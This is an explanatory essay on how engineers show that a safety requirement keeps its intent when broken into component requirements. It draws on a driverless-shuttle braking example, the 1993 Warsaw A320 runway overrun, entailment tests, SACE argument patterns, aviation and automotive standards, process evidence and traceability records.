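# Evidence that a safety requirement keeps its intent when it is broken down into component requirements

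## What it means for a safety requirement's intent to survive decomposition

A safety requirement states a behaviour or property that a system or component must have to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. Engineers usually write the first safety requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft or a vehicle, and then decompose them, which means replacing them with more detailed requirements on the parts of their chosen design. Each decomposed requirement is a parent, and the requirements that replace it are its children. Each level of design detail is a tier. For example, a vehicle could be one tier, its perception subsystem the next, and the detector inside that subsystem the one after. The children at one tier become the parents at the next.

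A team can meet every child requirement and still fail to achieve the parent's purpose. For example, suppose the top-tier requirement for a driverless shuttle bus, which travels at up to 30 km/h in a pedestrian area, is to stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path. This requirement has three children: the perception subsystem shall detect the pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 15 m away, the controller shall apply the brakes within 0.5 s of detection, and the brakes shall slow the shuttle at 4 m/s². At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/2a. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, the shuttle travels 4.2 m before the brakes act and 8.7 m during braking, for a total of 12.9 m. That leaves a margin of about 2 m.

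In rain, the wet road limits deceleration to 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance grows to 18.1 m, and the shuttle is still moving at about 14 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. The brake supplier met its requirement in tests on a dry track, and the perception and control teams met theirs too.

The decomposition relied on a domain assumption, which is a statement about the world rather than the system. The assumption here is that the road has enough grip for the shuttle to decelerate at 3.2 m/s² or more. Given the other two child requirements, the shuttle stops within 15 m only if this holds. Design choices can also produce requirements with no direct parent, called derived requirements. For example, if the designers choose a camera for detection, someone has to require that it still works in rain, which the requirement to stop for a pedestrian does not mention.

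An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when that property is safety. Any assurance case for a system built in tiers needs a decomposition claim, which is the claim that the child requirements adequately capture the parent requirement's intent. The intent is what the parent is meant to achieve, including anything its wording leaves unsaid. "ASIL decomposition", in the automotive standard ISO 26262, is a different operation, in which engineers split an integrity level (a grade of required rigour) across redundant parts.

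### Why the top requirement never holds all the detail

In 2013 three software safety researchers at the University of York set out a few principles that they saw behind the many standards for aviation, rail, automotive and other safety-critical software. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, state the second one as follows: "The intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition." Separate principles cover whether the top requirements address the right hazards and whether the finished software satisfies its requirements. Testing code against its own detailed requirements therefore cannot settle the decomposition claim, since those detailed requirements are the thing in doubt. (Their vocabulary differs a little from the one above: they note that people often use "derived" for any requirement written for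 a more detailed design.)

Hawkins and colleagues accept that a top-level requirement could in theory contain everything that matters, but they call this impossible in practice because designers make decisions throughout development, and each decision calls for more detail in the requirements that nobody can know beforehand. For example, the author of "stop for a pedestrian" cannot specify a lens heater while the choice between camera and radar is still open. Checking the child requirements therefore takes more than comparing them with the text of their parent. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, a companion paper by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, adds that people commonly leave a good deal unstated or deliberately undefined, so anyone judging a decomposition has to consider what the high-level requirement was intended to mean as well as its wording.

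*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, applies the principle to autonomous systems. It repeats the argument about late design decisions and adds the complexity of the operating environment as another reason why some information always stays implicit.

### The Warsaw landing

Hawkins and colleagues' main illustration of lost intent is the accident involving Lufthansa flight 2904. On 14 September 1993 the Airbus A320, with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One pilot and one passenger died.

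An A320 slows down on the ground using wheel brakes, thrust reversers, and spoilers, which are panels on the wing that destroy its lift. Reversers or spoilers that deployed in flight could be catastrophic, so the parent requirement is that they deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground. Hawkins and colleagues consider this requirement perfectly valid.

Software has no direct view of "on the ground", though. It has sensors, and so the detailed requirements put measurable conditions in place of the phrase. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives them. The spoilers would extend if the shock-absorbing struts on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed both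 struts compressed, with no alternative. The crew had no override. (Hawkins and colleagues give the strut condition as over 12 tons on each gear. The official figure is about half that, and 12 tons looks like the load for the two gears together.)

The tower had passed on a report of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind along the approach, so the crew flew faster than normal. They also banked to the right against an expected crosswind. At touchdown they had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right main gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the recorders registered the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. In those nine seconds, the pilots selected full reverse thrust and pressed the wheel brakes, but neither worked. Once the left strut compressed, the spoilers extended fully within two seconds, the wheel brakes took hold after about four, and the reversers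 reached full power within five. By then too little runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on.

Both proxies for "on the ground" had failed, for different reasons. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, a numerical reconstruction of the landing, Clive Leyman (1996), an engineer with earlier ties to Airbus, estimates that at 149 knots with full flap, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft weighing about 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the two struts needed a combined 12.6. He estimates that even a wings-level touchdown would have caused a delay of about four seconds. Spoilers normally remove this lift and press the wheels onto the runway. At Warsaw, the logic kept the spoilers retracted until there was enough weight on the wheels, which slowed the transfer of weight needed to deploy them.

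The wheel-speed condition did not help, because standing water made the tyres aquaplane and they slid without spinning up. Most retellings mention only the aquaplaning, but on the commission's wording both wheels had to reach 72 knots, and the left one was barely touching the runway, if at all, so better grip under the right wheel would not have been enough.

The accident supports the second principle, with some qualifications, because the software did what its requirements specified and those requirements were wrong for that runway on that evening. The official report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. Its description of the system exempts them from the strut condition, but its account of the rollout says the left strut armed all three devices. The effect of the logic is clear only for the spoilers and reversers. The commission also attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and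 treated the design as an influence on them. Leyman's calculations support giving the design and the crew's decisions more equal weight. Without the braking delay the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 m, just inside the runway, and with less excess airspeed it would have stopped at 2,700 m. (He also gives a figure of 2,510 m for different brake logic, but that figure removes the aquaplaning too.) These are estimates with thin margins, and he argues against singling out any one cause.

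### The entailment test

In the 1990s, the requirements engineering researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what makes a set of child requirements enough to satisfy its parent. By Zave's account, their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* explains precisely what requirements, specifications and domain knowledge are and how they relate. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement, one that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about that environment. Domain knowledge is needed to connect the specification to the requirement.

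van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, writes the relation as

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

If the machine satisfies its specification, and the assumptions and the known properties of the domain hold, and all of these are consistent with one another, then the requirement must hold as well. The consistency clause matters because contradictory premises entail anything. For a decomposition into parts, the children take the place of SPEC and the parent takes the place of Req:

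{child requirements, domain assumptions} ⊨ parent requirement

A satisfaction argument is a written explanation of why the component requirements together satisfy the safety requirement they came from. Engineers can chain these arguments tier by tier, from a component's specification up to the concern that started the project.

For the shuttle, the three child requirements and the stopping formula entail the parent requirement only with the added premise that the road always allows braking at 3.2 m/s². The test is useful because it makes this missing premise explicit so that someone can check it, and on the shuttle's route in November the premise is false.

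Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, argues that the derivation in the Warsaw case may have been correct but used a false domain property: that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The strut condition needed a similar premise, that a landed aircraft soon puts 6,300 kg on each main gear.

The usual account of Warsaw overlooks that the parent requirement, as Hawkins and colleagues word it, was met throughout. It says that spoilers and reversers deploy *only* when the aircraft is on the ground. Child requirements with stricter conditions than "on the ground" entail this, but so would a design that never deployed the devices. The system failed to meet the other half of the intent, which is that the devices deploy promptly after landing. If the parent omits that half, the children pass the entailment test, but if it is included, they pass only when the false premise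 is added. Somebody therefore has to recover the unstated part of the intent and include it in the parent before the test is of much use.

In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues want validation to focus on the "semantic equivalence" of requirements at different tiers. Strict equivalence would mean that the children entail the parent and the parent entails the children. The second condition is too strong, because the children record one of several designs that would satisfy the parent, so they are nearly always more demanding than the parent. For example, a shuttle that detects pedestrians at 20 m and brakes at only 3 m/s² stops in 15.7 m, which satisfies the parent but violates the brake requirement. The guidance itself explains the check in the weaker sense, as whether each higher-level requirement can be satisfied if this tier's requirements are correctly implemented.

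Sufficiency is the right standard for whole requirements, but a term that a child requirement substitutes for one of its parent's should be close to equivalent if it is used both to forbid and to permit an action. For example, if the software uses "both struts compressed" in place of "on the ground", both to forbid deployment in the air and to permit it after landing, then the two conditions must be true or false together, or nearly so.

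### The argument in SACE, claim by claim

SACE provides argument patterns, which are templates that a project fills in with its own requirements and evidence. Stage 4 of the process covers safety requirements, and the team repeats it at each tier. Tier 0 is the whole system, and its requirements cover behaviour visible from outside. At each lower tier, the team writes new requirements from the parent requirements and the current design. It then checks that the new requirements capture the parents' intent, records the reasons in a justification report, and completes the argument.

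The argument has three claims. The top claim, G4.1, is that the team has adequately allocated, decomposed and interpreted the requirements of the tier above. For the shuttle, this means that each duty is assigned to a suitable subsystem, that the duties together ensure the shuttle stops in time, and that each child requirement fits the design of the part responsible for it. G4.2 is the narrower claim that, given the design, the requirements at this tier adequately capture the intent of those they inherit. G4.3 is the claim, made separately for each parent requirement, that one or more requirements at this tier adequately capture that parent. The justification report is the only evidence in the argument, and it supports the G4.3 claims directly.

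With this pattern, a missing parent requirement will be noticed, but the word "adequately" leaves open how much justification is needed. A justification report for the shuttle could contain the stopping-distance calculation, the 3.2 m/s² assumption and friction measurements from the route, or just an engineer's statement that the child requirements are sufficient. Either would fit the pattern. Hawkins and colleagues do require more than a statement that two requirements are related. They write that some explanation of why the relationship suffices must go with it, and suggest "rich traceability", a way of recording the reasons behind links. They also expect the job to be harder for autonomous systems because of large semantic gaps, the differences between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The shuttle's detector is probably a learned component, whose behaviour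 comes from training on data and not from written rules, and nobody has a complete written rule for what counts as a pedestrian.

### How intent gets lost

The cases above, with a few more from the same literature, suggest five ways in which a decomposition goes wrong.

- A dropped condition. Some part of the parent's scope reaches none of the children. The shuttle must stop for any pedestrian, but a detection requirement may end up covering adults only. SACE has a close relative of this, a shuttle whose operating model lists "people" and so misses safety-relevant differences between children and adults.
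- A poor proxy. The child uses something measurable in place of what matters, and the two come apart. van Lamsweerde has a car that releases its handbrake when engine speed rises, on the theory that the driver wants to pull away. Switching on the air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can come off with nobody intending to go anywhere.
- An unstated assumption. Road grip is one example. Assumptions about people are easy to miss as well: Hawkins and colleagues mention a cockpit warning that appears exactly as required, on a display so busy that the pilot may not notice it.
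- A wrong allocation. The requirement lands on a part that cannot deliver it alone. No brake can produce 4 m/s² on a road that allows 2.5, so some of the duty belongs to whatever sets the speed. Holding the shuttle to 27 km/h in the wet would bring the stopping distance down to 15 m, with no margin. Bought-in parts raise the same problem, since a project may find, after choosing a third-party sensor, that it cannot fully meet the requirement written for it.
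- An unforeseen interaction. Each requirement looks reasonable and the combination is dangerous. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth suffered false indications and dangerous autopilot behaviour. An accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly disregarded it in favour of a backup. A restart, however, cleared the record of the fault, and when the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken unit.

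Hawkins and colleagues place the 777 case under a separate principle, on hazardous side effects of design, and SACE also covers such failures in a separate stage. This separation makes sense because claim G4.3 covers one parent requirement at a time, so checking it would not naturally reveal a conflict between the children of two different parents. But it also means that a completed Stage 4 argument mostly does not address this last kind of loss.

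The categories overlap. The Warsaw case involved both a poor proxy and the unstated assumptions behind it. The shuttle's wet-road failure could fit three categories, depending on whether engineers fix it by rewriting the brake requirement, documenting the grip it assumes or slowing the vehicle down.

### What evidence is there to offer?

*A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) sets out what defence suppliers should provide to support the safety case for a larger platform. For each principle, it lists the types of evidence suppliers would typically use and the limits of each. Its table for decomposition, an early list of such evidence, has only two rows. The right-hand column below applies them to the shuttle.

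| Evidence type | Limit given by Hawkins and Kelly | In the shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis | Relies on the accuracy of the model's assumptions | A proof that takes 4 m/s² as a constant is valid, and no use in the rain |
| Manual design review | Subjective and not repeatable | One reviewer thinks of wet roads and another does not |

Hawkins and Kelly do not list testing as evidence that decomposition preserves a requirement's intent. They list it, along with field experience, as evidence that software satisfies its requirements, which is a different claim. Leaving out tests derived from the child requirements is reasonable, because such tests repeat any error in those requirements. For example, if a child requirement covers braking only on a dry track, a test derived from it can pass even if the vehicle cannot stop safely on a wet one. Leaving out tests of the whole vehicle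 against the parent requirement is less clearly reasonable.

The two limits also share a cause, which is that the documents may be incomplete. In their table for satisfaction, Hawkins and Kelly warn that a review can reveal errors only in what the documents contain, and the same is true of a review of a decomposition. If friction appears nowhere in the requirements or the design, the formal model will probably leave it out, and a reviewer working from the same documents has to supply it from memory. Hawkins and Kelly advise that a supplier may need several forms of evidence to reach the required level of assurance. For the most critical software contributions, they define that level as "no uncertainty" about the correctness of the decomposition. Even together, a proof and a review seem unlikely to reach it, because the proof depends on its assumptions and the review on its reviewer.

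## Evidence that a systematic process was followed

Assurance cases often include process evidence, meaning records that show how a team arrived at the child requirements, although Hawkins and Kelly's table has no row for them. Typical examples are plans, a defined method for each tier, recorded design decisions (such as the reasons for choosing a camera), assumption logs, records of what happened to derived requirements, proof that the people who wrote the requirements were competent and those who checked them were independent, and audit reports.

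### One tier, step by step

Standards and handbooks put the steps in different orders, and teams repeat them whenever the design changes, but the steps for one tier are roughly as follows. The examples come from breaking down the shuttle's stopping requirement into requirements on perception, control and brakes.

1. Plan the work. The team chooses a method for this tier and names the people who will write and check the requirements. This leaves a plan, with training and experience records for those people.
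2. Fix the inputs. The team notes which versions of the parent requirements and the design it is using. This leaves a baseline, without which nobody can later tell which design the children belong to.
3. Make design decisions. This leaves a decision log, with an entry such as "camera, not radar" and the reasons.
4. List the domain assumptions. This leaves an assumption log, in which each entry has a value, a source and a person responsible for checking it.
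5. Write the child requirements and allocate each to a part. This leaves a requirements specification, ideally with a short rationale for each requirement.
6. Flag the derived requirements and send them to the safety engineers. This leaves the flagged list and the engineers' reply.
7. Validate the children against the parent. This leaves a validation report, or in SACE a justification report, with the signature of someone who did not write the requirements.
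8. Audit the work and control later changes. This leaves an audit report and a change log.

The sixth step is needed because a derived requirement may have no parent to compare it with. Suppose the perception team ignores any detection that lasts less than 0.2 s, to reduce false alarms. The stopping requirement doesn't mention this filter, but the shuttle travels 1.7 m in 0.2 s, so the camera now has to detect a pedestrian at 16.7 m to report one at 15 m. A safety engineer who sees the new requirement can ask whether the camera can do this in poor light.

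### What the standards require

Civil aviation certification authorities usually judge a company's system development against ARP4754B, a 2023 guideline, and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761A. *Safety Requirements Management Process in Aerospace System Design* (Maheve, 2026) describes development and safety assessment as a loop. Safety engineers first work out how each function could fail and how severe the effect would be. As the architecture takes shape, they analyse it and write further safety requirements, which can force design changes and further analysis. The team should report new system-level requirements back to the aircraft level. Under ARP4754B, engineers treat derived requirements like the other requirements of the same phase.

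DO-178C, the 2011 guidance on airborne software, applies once a requirement is assigned to software. Developers write high-level software requirements from the system requirements, then low-level requirements from the high-level ones. For the more critical software, they must verify at each step that the lower-level requirements comply with the higher-level ones, and at the two most critical levels someone other than the author must check this. Developers must also pass derived requirements back to the system engineers, including those doing the safety assessment.

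Car makers who follow ISO 26262 start from safety goals and write functional safety requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software ones. Under the standard, a set of safety requirements is complete only if the requirements at each level fully implement all those at the level above, which is close to the claim that a requirement keeps its intent when it is broken down. If a later analysis finds a hazard that no safety goal covers, the team must take it back to the hazard analysis. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has a similar chain, from overall safety requirements through allocation to software. It also requires an independent assessment by a separate person, department or organisation, depending on the stakes.

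*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Committees have been revising both standards, so a project team should confirm which edition its assessor will apply.

Maheve, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, complains that the aviation guidelines set out a framework but no standard way to manage requirements, so companies interpret them differently and end up redoing work. Maheve also often sees safety engineers join only once the architecture and circuit diagrams are finished. Such a project can still produce every expected document, which is a good reason to check when each was written. An assumption log filled in the week before the audit is poor evidence that anyone considered the assumptions when choosing the design.

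In *Elaboration of Safety Requirements*, Forsberg, Mårbring Isaksson and colleagues at the aircraft maker Saab and Mälardalen University make much the same complaint about the previous edition, ARP4754A. They propose a four-step method to fill the gap: refine the system requirement to fit the chosen architecture, validate the result, decompose it into hardware and software requirements, and validate again. Each time, the team draws a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous event to the failures that could cause it.

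One example is the control system for an aircraft's wing flaps. One computing lane commands the flaps and a second monitors the first, so the flaps move wrongly only if the command lane fails and the monitor does not stop it. The fault tree represents this as an AND gate, which protects against a wrong movement only to the extent that the two failures are independent. The team therefore writes requirements that the lanes control the flaps independently, that each can shut the computer down without the other, and that communication between them does not compromise their independence. Most of these requirements have a one-sentence rationale. The validation step then checks that the new requirements cover every dependency and assumption in the fault tree and the design description.

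Forsberg and colleagues developed the method after an earlier project had gone wrong. That project's team refined and decomposed its safety requirements late, and nobody validated its assumptions about software integrity during the preliminary safety assessment. This led to a common-mode problem, in which one cause can defeat parts that are supposed to fail independently. Safety engineers caught it in the final assessment, a later step of the same process, when corrections tend to be expensive. The case shows a skipped process step leading to a bad decomposition, but it is a single case that Forsberg and colleagues describe in a few sentences.

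### The FAA handbook

In 2009 two engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins wrote a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Lempia and Miller (2009), in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, recommend eleven practices, in roughly this order:

1. write an overview of the system
2. decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin
3. describe how people and other systems will use it
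4. list the assumptions about the environment
5. arrange the system's functions into an architecture
6. adjust that architecture to the constraints of building it
7. define the system's modes
8. specify behaviour and performance in detail
9. write the requirements for the software
10. divide the system's requirements among its subsystems
11. record the reasons behind requirements and assumptions

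The handbook is advice, not certification policy. Its approach builds on the four-variable model of David Parnas and Jan Madey, which separates the quantities in the world that a system monitors and controls from the inputs and outputs of its software. For the shuttle, the distance to the pedestrian is a monitored variable, and the software has to estimate it from the camera image, which is an input.

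Several of the detailed steps apply directly to decomposition. Engineers give a rationale for each assumption about the environment and document any changes to the assumptions when they revise the architecture. When they allocate requirements to a subsystem, they identify the assumptions it shares with the parent system and any new ones introduced by its own monitored and controlled variables. They check that delays and tolerances remain consistent between tiers. They flag design decisions as derived requirements and write down the rationale as early as possible, separately from the requirements.

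According to the companion volume, *Requirements Engineering Management Findings Report* (2009), Lempia and Miller validated the practices by applying them to the same two examples that illustrate the handbook, a thermostat for an infant incubator and a simple flight control system. Experts in requirements, safety analysis and certification also reviewed the text regularly. This makes it plausible that engineers can follow the practices, but it does not show how many bad decompositions the practices would catch. Measuring that would require planting faulty decompositions in a set of projects and comparing teams that use the handbook with teams that do not.

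The same project's survey of the avionics industry suggested that companies rarely used the best practices from the literature. Sixteen years after DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was published, respondents still had many questions about how to specify and manage requirements under it. So, at least in 2009, an assessor could learn rather little from a company's compliance with a standard about which requirements methods it had used.

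### The Warwick and Wayve framework

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, organise an assurance case by stages of development. They divide the work into three phases: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment. The phases contain five, six and four stages respectively. Within each of the fifteen stages they make claims about six factors, which they adapt from manufacturing quality control:

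- Material: the artefacts, such as requirements, datasets and test results
- Method: the procedures people use to produce them
- Machine: the tools
- Man: the people responsible
- Environment: the organisation, its policies and the physical conditions of the work
- Measurement: the evaluation of the other five

Each of the other five factors needs both a claim and a measurement of its evidence, so every stage has ten subcases, and the complete case has at least 150 subcases.

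Chen and colleagues apply the framework to Wayve's AV2.0 driving system and present three of its fifteen worksheets. In the worksheet on requirements artefacts, the evidence for the analysis stage includes the refined requirements, and a validation report assesses them against published quality criteria, including alignment with the high-level requirements. Chen and colleagues make no separate entries for the stages of specifying and checking requirements because they consider the analysis stage to cover both. Much of the evidence elsewhere is administrative. For instance, the test manager's résumé supports the claim that suitable people planned the tests, and a report on the manager's qualifications supports the résumé.

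This is mostly a decomposition of claims about the development process, not of a safety requirement onto parts. AV2.0 uses a single neural network for all driving tasks, so it has no separate perception and control subsystems that could each be given requirements. The decomposition claim belongs near the top of the argument, where Chen and colleagues replace "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements" and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. This side claim is false for the shuttle, and a team could gather good evidence for a large share of the 150 subcases without noticing.

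Chen and colleagues say that the framework ensures exhaustive coverage of safety arguments, but the case study shows only that they could fill in some of the worksheets. It does not test the framework on a decomposition known to be bad. They also accept that their qualitative measures are not enough to support arguments from complex evidence.

### The dispute over process evidence

Many software safety standards assign a system an integrity or assurance level and prescribe more demanding techniques at higher levels. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid questioned how much evidence there was that this worked. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly develop the criticism in *Software Safety Arguments*. Developers and assessors accept that following the prescribed techniques achieves the required level of safety, but they usually cannot check whether it did. Software failures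 are hard to identify in accidents, companies keep failure data to themselves, and the required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by observation. Evidence that developers followed the process therefore does not by itself show that the product is safe.

They also cite a static analysis of safety-critical code in the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft as a sign that software from a process-based approach may fall short. The aircraft's requirements came from a method called CoRE, one of the foundations of the FAA handbook. But analyzing code does not test the requirements behind it, so the case provides little evidence about decomposition either way.

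Weaver and colleagues instead sort evidence by its role. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is soundly based, for example because competent people produced it and it relates to the delivered version. Reinforcement evidence, such as a service record, extends direct evidence to a more demanding goal. Process records are mainly backing, and Weaver and colleagues expect most goals to need both direct and backing evidence. For the shuttle, the stopping-distance calculation with measured road friction is direct evidence, and the record of who measured the friction, and when, is backing.

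Forsberg and colleagues, who defend process evidence, note that no known method can calculate a failure rate for design faults or prove that there are none, so aircraft developers rely on a disciplined process together with independent and dissimilar components. Regulators who ask for safety cases still rely on process too. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, a paper on nuclear software, quotes the UK's 2006 nuclear safety principles, which call for compliance with appropriate standards and practices where reliability depends significantly on software. The UK regime otherwise sets goals and leaves the methods to the operator.

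Lempia and Miller also report a well-known study at TRW in which correcting a requirements error cost ten times as much during unit testing as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much after deployment. These figures give a strong reason to look for errors early, at each tier, but they are not evidence that the prescribed steps find them.

Critics and defenders of process evidence disagree less than their argument suggests. The critics still use process records as backing, and the defenders seldom claim that records alone prove safety. The remaining question is how to get from process records to a conclusion about safety. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe a "large inductive gap" between the integrity of software and assurance about the process behind it, and propose to narrow it with an explicit argument about the product.

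In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid use one example, the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system, to compare building an assurance case with following prescriptive guidance. They conclude that the approaches complement each other, and that even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard needs an argument to explain how the evidence supports safety. The researchers already favoured assurance arguments, and they based their comparison on reasoning, without counting the errors that each approach would find. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework also still needed validation.

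Gaps in the process evidence seem to weaken the decomposition claim more than complete evidence strengthens it. If a team has no assumption log, or never sent its derived requirements to the safety engineers, an assessor has a specific reason to doubt the claim, which assurance engineers call a defeater. Complete records remove that doubt but add only modest support, because the available studies do not show how often teams with complete records still get the decomposition wrong.

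### The dry-road assumption in the shuttle's records

The shuttle team should have recorded its dry-road assumption at step 4, when it chose 4 m/s² as the braking requirement. Engineers following the FAA handbook have two opportunities to record such an assumption, first when they identify the environmental assumptions for the whole shuttle and again when they allocate requirements to the brakes. A useful entry would be something like "the road allows braking at 3.2 m/s² or more everywhere on the route, in all weather in which the shuttle runs", with friction measurements as its source and a named person to check it. Anyone who looked for November measurements to support this entry would have found the problem.

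The team could also complete all eight steps and miss the assumption about grip. An assumption log might have forty entries and none on grip, because nobody thought of it. An auditor who checks that every entry has an owner, a source and a signature would find nothing wrong. Or the team might write "normal road conditions", which the brake supplier takes to mean a dry track and the operator takes to include rain. The supplier's test report presumably gives the state of the track, so the relevant fact may already be in the files, but as a test condition and not as an assumption about the route.

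The method a team uses affects which assumptions it is likely to notice. A team that finds its assumptions by drawing fault trees could easily leave out a wet road, because a wet road is not a failed component. Chen and colleagues point to the same limit in ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed, including gaps in its specification. In Chen and colleagues' framework, "Environment" mainly means the organisation that develops the vehicle. Weather would belong with the requirements artefacts, in the definition of the vehicle's permitted operating conditions, and somebody would still have to connect "rain" in that definition with the number in the brake requirement.

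## Traceability records and the reasons behind the links

Hawkins and colleagues expect the requirements at each tier to be traceable to the requirements above and to preserve their intent. A project's requirements can be traceable without preserving that intent. Traceability is much easier to check, because a tool can do it by counting links.

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a parent requirement and one of its children. Engineers trace forward from a requirement to its children, the design, the code and the tests, and backward from an item to the requirement, law or person it came from. Links can be recorded in almost any medium. *Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of the textbook *Requirements Engineering* by Elizabeth Hull, Ken Jackson and Jeremy Dick, describes a consultant's visit to a defence contractor just before a customer's traceability audit. The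 requirements document lay along one side of the office floor and the code listing along the other, with pieces of string taped between them. A database can record the same links and is easier to search.

Links help reviewers find parent requirements that have no children, which may mean that nobody has taken them on. They also help reviewers find child requirements that have no parents. These may be unnecessary, or they may be derived requirements that the safety engineers need to see. Both checks are forms of coverage analysis.

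In impact analysis, engineers follow the links from a changed requirement to find which others they need to recheck. Every linked requirement counts as suspect until an engineer has checked it. One change can make many requirements suspect, because a child of the changed requirement may also serve a second parent, which then becomes suspect along with its other children.

A child requirement with more than one parent is worth checking even when nothing has changed. Suppose the shuttle must also avoid throwing standing passengers off their feet. The brake requirement then has two parents, one that is easier to meet with hard braking and one that is easier to meet with gentle braking. An engineer who follows the backward links from the brake requirement to both parents can see the conflict.

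### A complete trace table for the shuttle

Here is a trace table for the shuttle's stopping requirement.

| ID | Requirement | Traces back to | Traces forward to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Stop before reaching a pedestrian in the path | Hazard: shuttle hits a pedestrian | P1, C1, B1 |
| P1 | Detect the pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 15 m away | V1 | Detection test, passed |
| C1 | Apply the brakes within 0.5 s of detection | V1 | Controller timing test, passed |
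| B1 | Slow the shuttle at 4 m/s² | V1 | Dry-track brake test, passed |

A shuttle can still hit a pedestrian in the rain when its requirements have 100% coverage, with every requirement linked in both directions and every test passed.

Coverage would also be 100% if B1 required only 1 m/s², although the shuttle would then need 39 m to stop. It would still be 100% if someone deleted B1, because V1 would have two children left. This measure counts a parent as covered once it has at least one child, even if it needs more.

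The perception team's filter, which ignores any detection shorter than 0.2 s, has no parent, so it would lower the figure. That drop is a useful warning, but the quickest way to remove it is to link the filter to V1, which restores the figure to 100% without anyone checking whether the camera can pick out a pedestrian at 16.7 m.

Impact analysis has a similar blind spot. If someone extends V1 to cover cyclists, the links lead straight to P1. If the operator extends a summer service into November, they lead nowhere, because the road does not appear in the table. (Retraining a learned detector can also change what it does without a single edit to a requirement.)

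*Advanced Traceability* offers some subtler counts, including growth, the number of requirements that a parent turns into at the next tier. The chapter recommends a closer look at parents with unusually high or low growth because they may be badly written or harder than they look. This could help a team decide where to focus its review, but the shuttle's stopping requirement, with three children, would not stand out.

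### Putting the argument into the record

In what Hull, Jackson and Dick call rich traceability, each parent requirement links to its children through a satisfaction argument. In their main example, a driver must be able to take a military vehicle across "terrain type 4A", which is soft, wet mud. This requirement has three children: power to all the wheels, ground clearance of at least 25 cm, and a weight of no more than 1.5 tonnes. Plain links show only that these three relate to crossing the mud, so a non-expert cannot tell from them whether the three are enough.

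They are not, as a later version of the example shows. That version adds the domain knowledge that the terrain can support 0.5 tonne per axle, and a fourth requirement that the vehicle shall have three axles. The chapter does not comment on the addition, but without the fourth requirement, a two-axle vehicle weighing 1.5 tonnes could meet the three original requirements while putting 0.75 tonne on each axle. Nobody could see this problem from the original set, because the load limit per axle was not written down.

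The argument also records whether the parent needs all of its children or only some. In another example, a cooker must boil 10 litres of water in four minutes. Either an electric plate or a gas ring with a suitable gas supply is enough. Plain links show three children, but not that the electric plate is an alternative to the other two.

For the shuttle, a satisfaction argument could look like this. The opening words of the second item follow the chapter's recommended form.

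- **Parent:** V1, stop before reaching a pedestrian in the path.
- **Argument:** This requirement will be satisfied by detecting the pedestrian at 15 m and stopping within that distance. From 30 km/h the shuttle covers 4.2 m before the brakes act and 8.7 m during braking, 12.9 m in total.
- **Children, all needed:** P1, C1 and B1.
- **Domain assumption D1:** The pedestrian is visible and in the path when the shuttle is 15 m away.
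- **Domain assumption D2:** The road allows braking at 3.2 m/s² or more everywhere on the route, in all weather in which the shuttle runs. Source: none for wet roads. The only measurements come from the dry track.

D2 is the missing road condition, and its empty source shows that nobody has checked it. The argument also depends on a speed of 30 km/h, but none of the child requirements limits the shuttle to that speed. This is a second gap, because at 35 km/h the stopping distance is 16.7 m, which is too long even on a dry road.

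As with an assumption log, somebody still has to think of the road, and somebody else should judge whether the argument holds. A project can improve its chances of catching a missing assumption by making domain assumptions a compulsory field, because a reviewer can challenge an entry of "none".

Once an assumption is recorded, engineers can also follow its links when conditions change. The chapter mentions a series of accidents on the New York subway in the 1970s. The signalling software relied on an assumption about trains' stopping distances that was true at first. Over the years the trains became heavier and took longer distances to stop, so the unchanged software no longer met its requirements.

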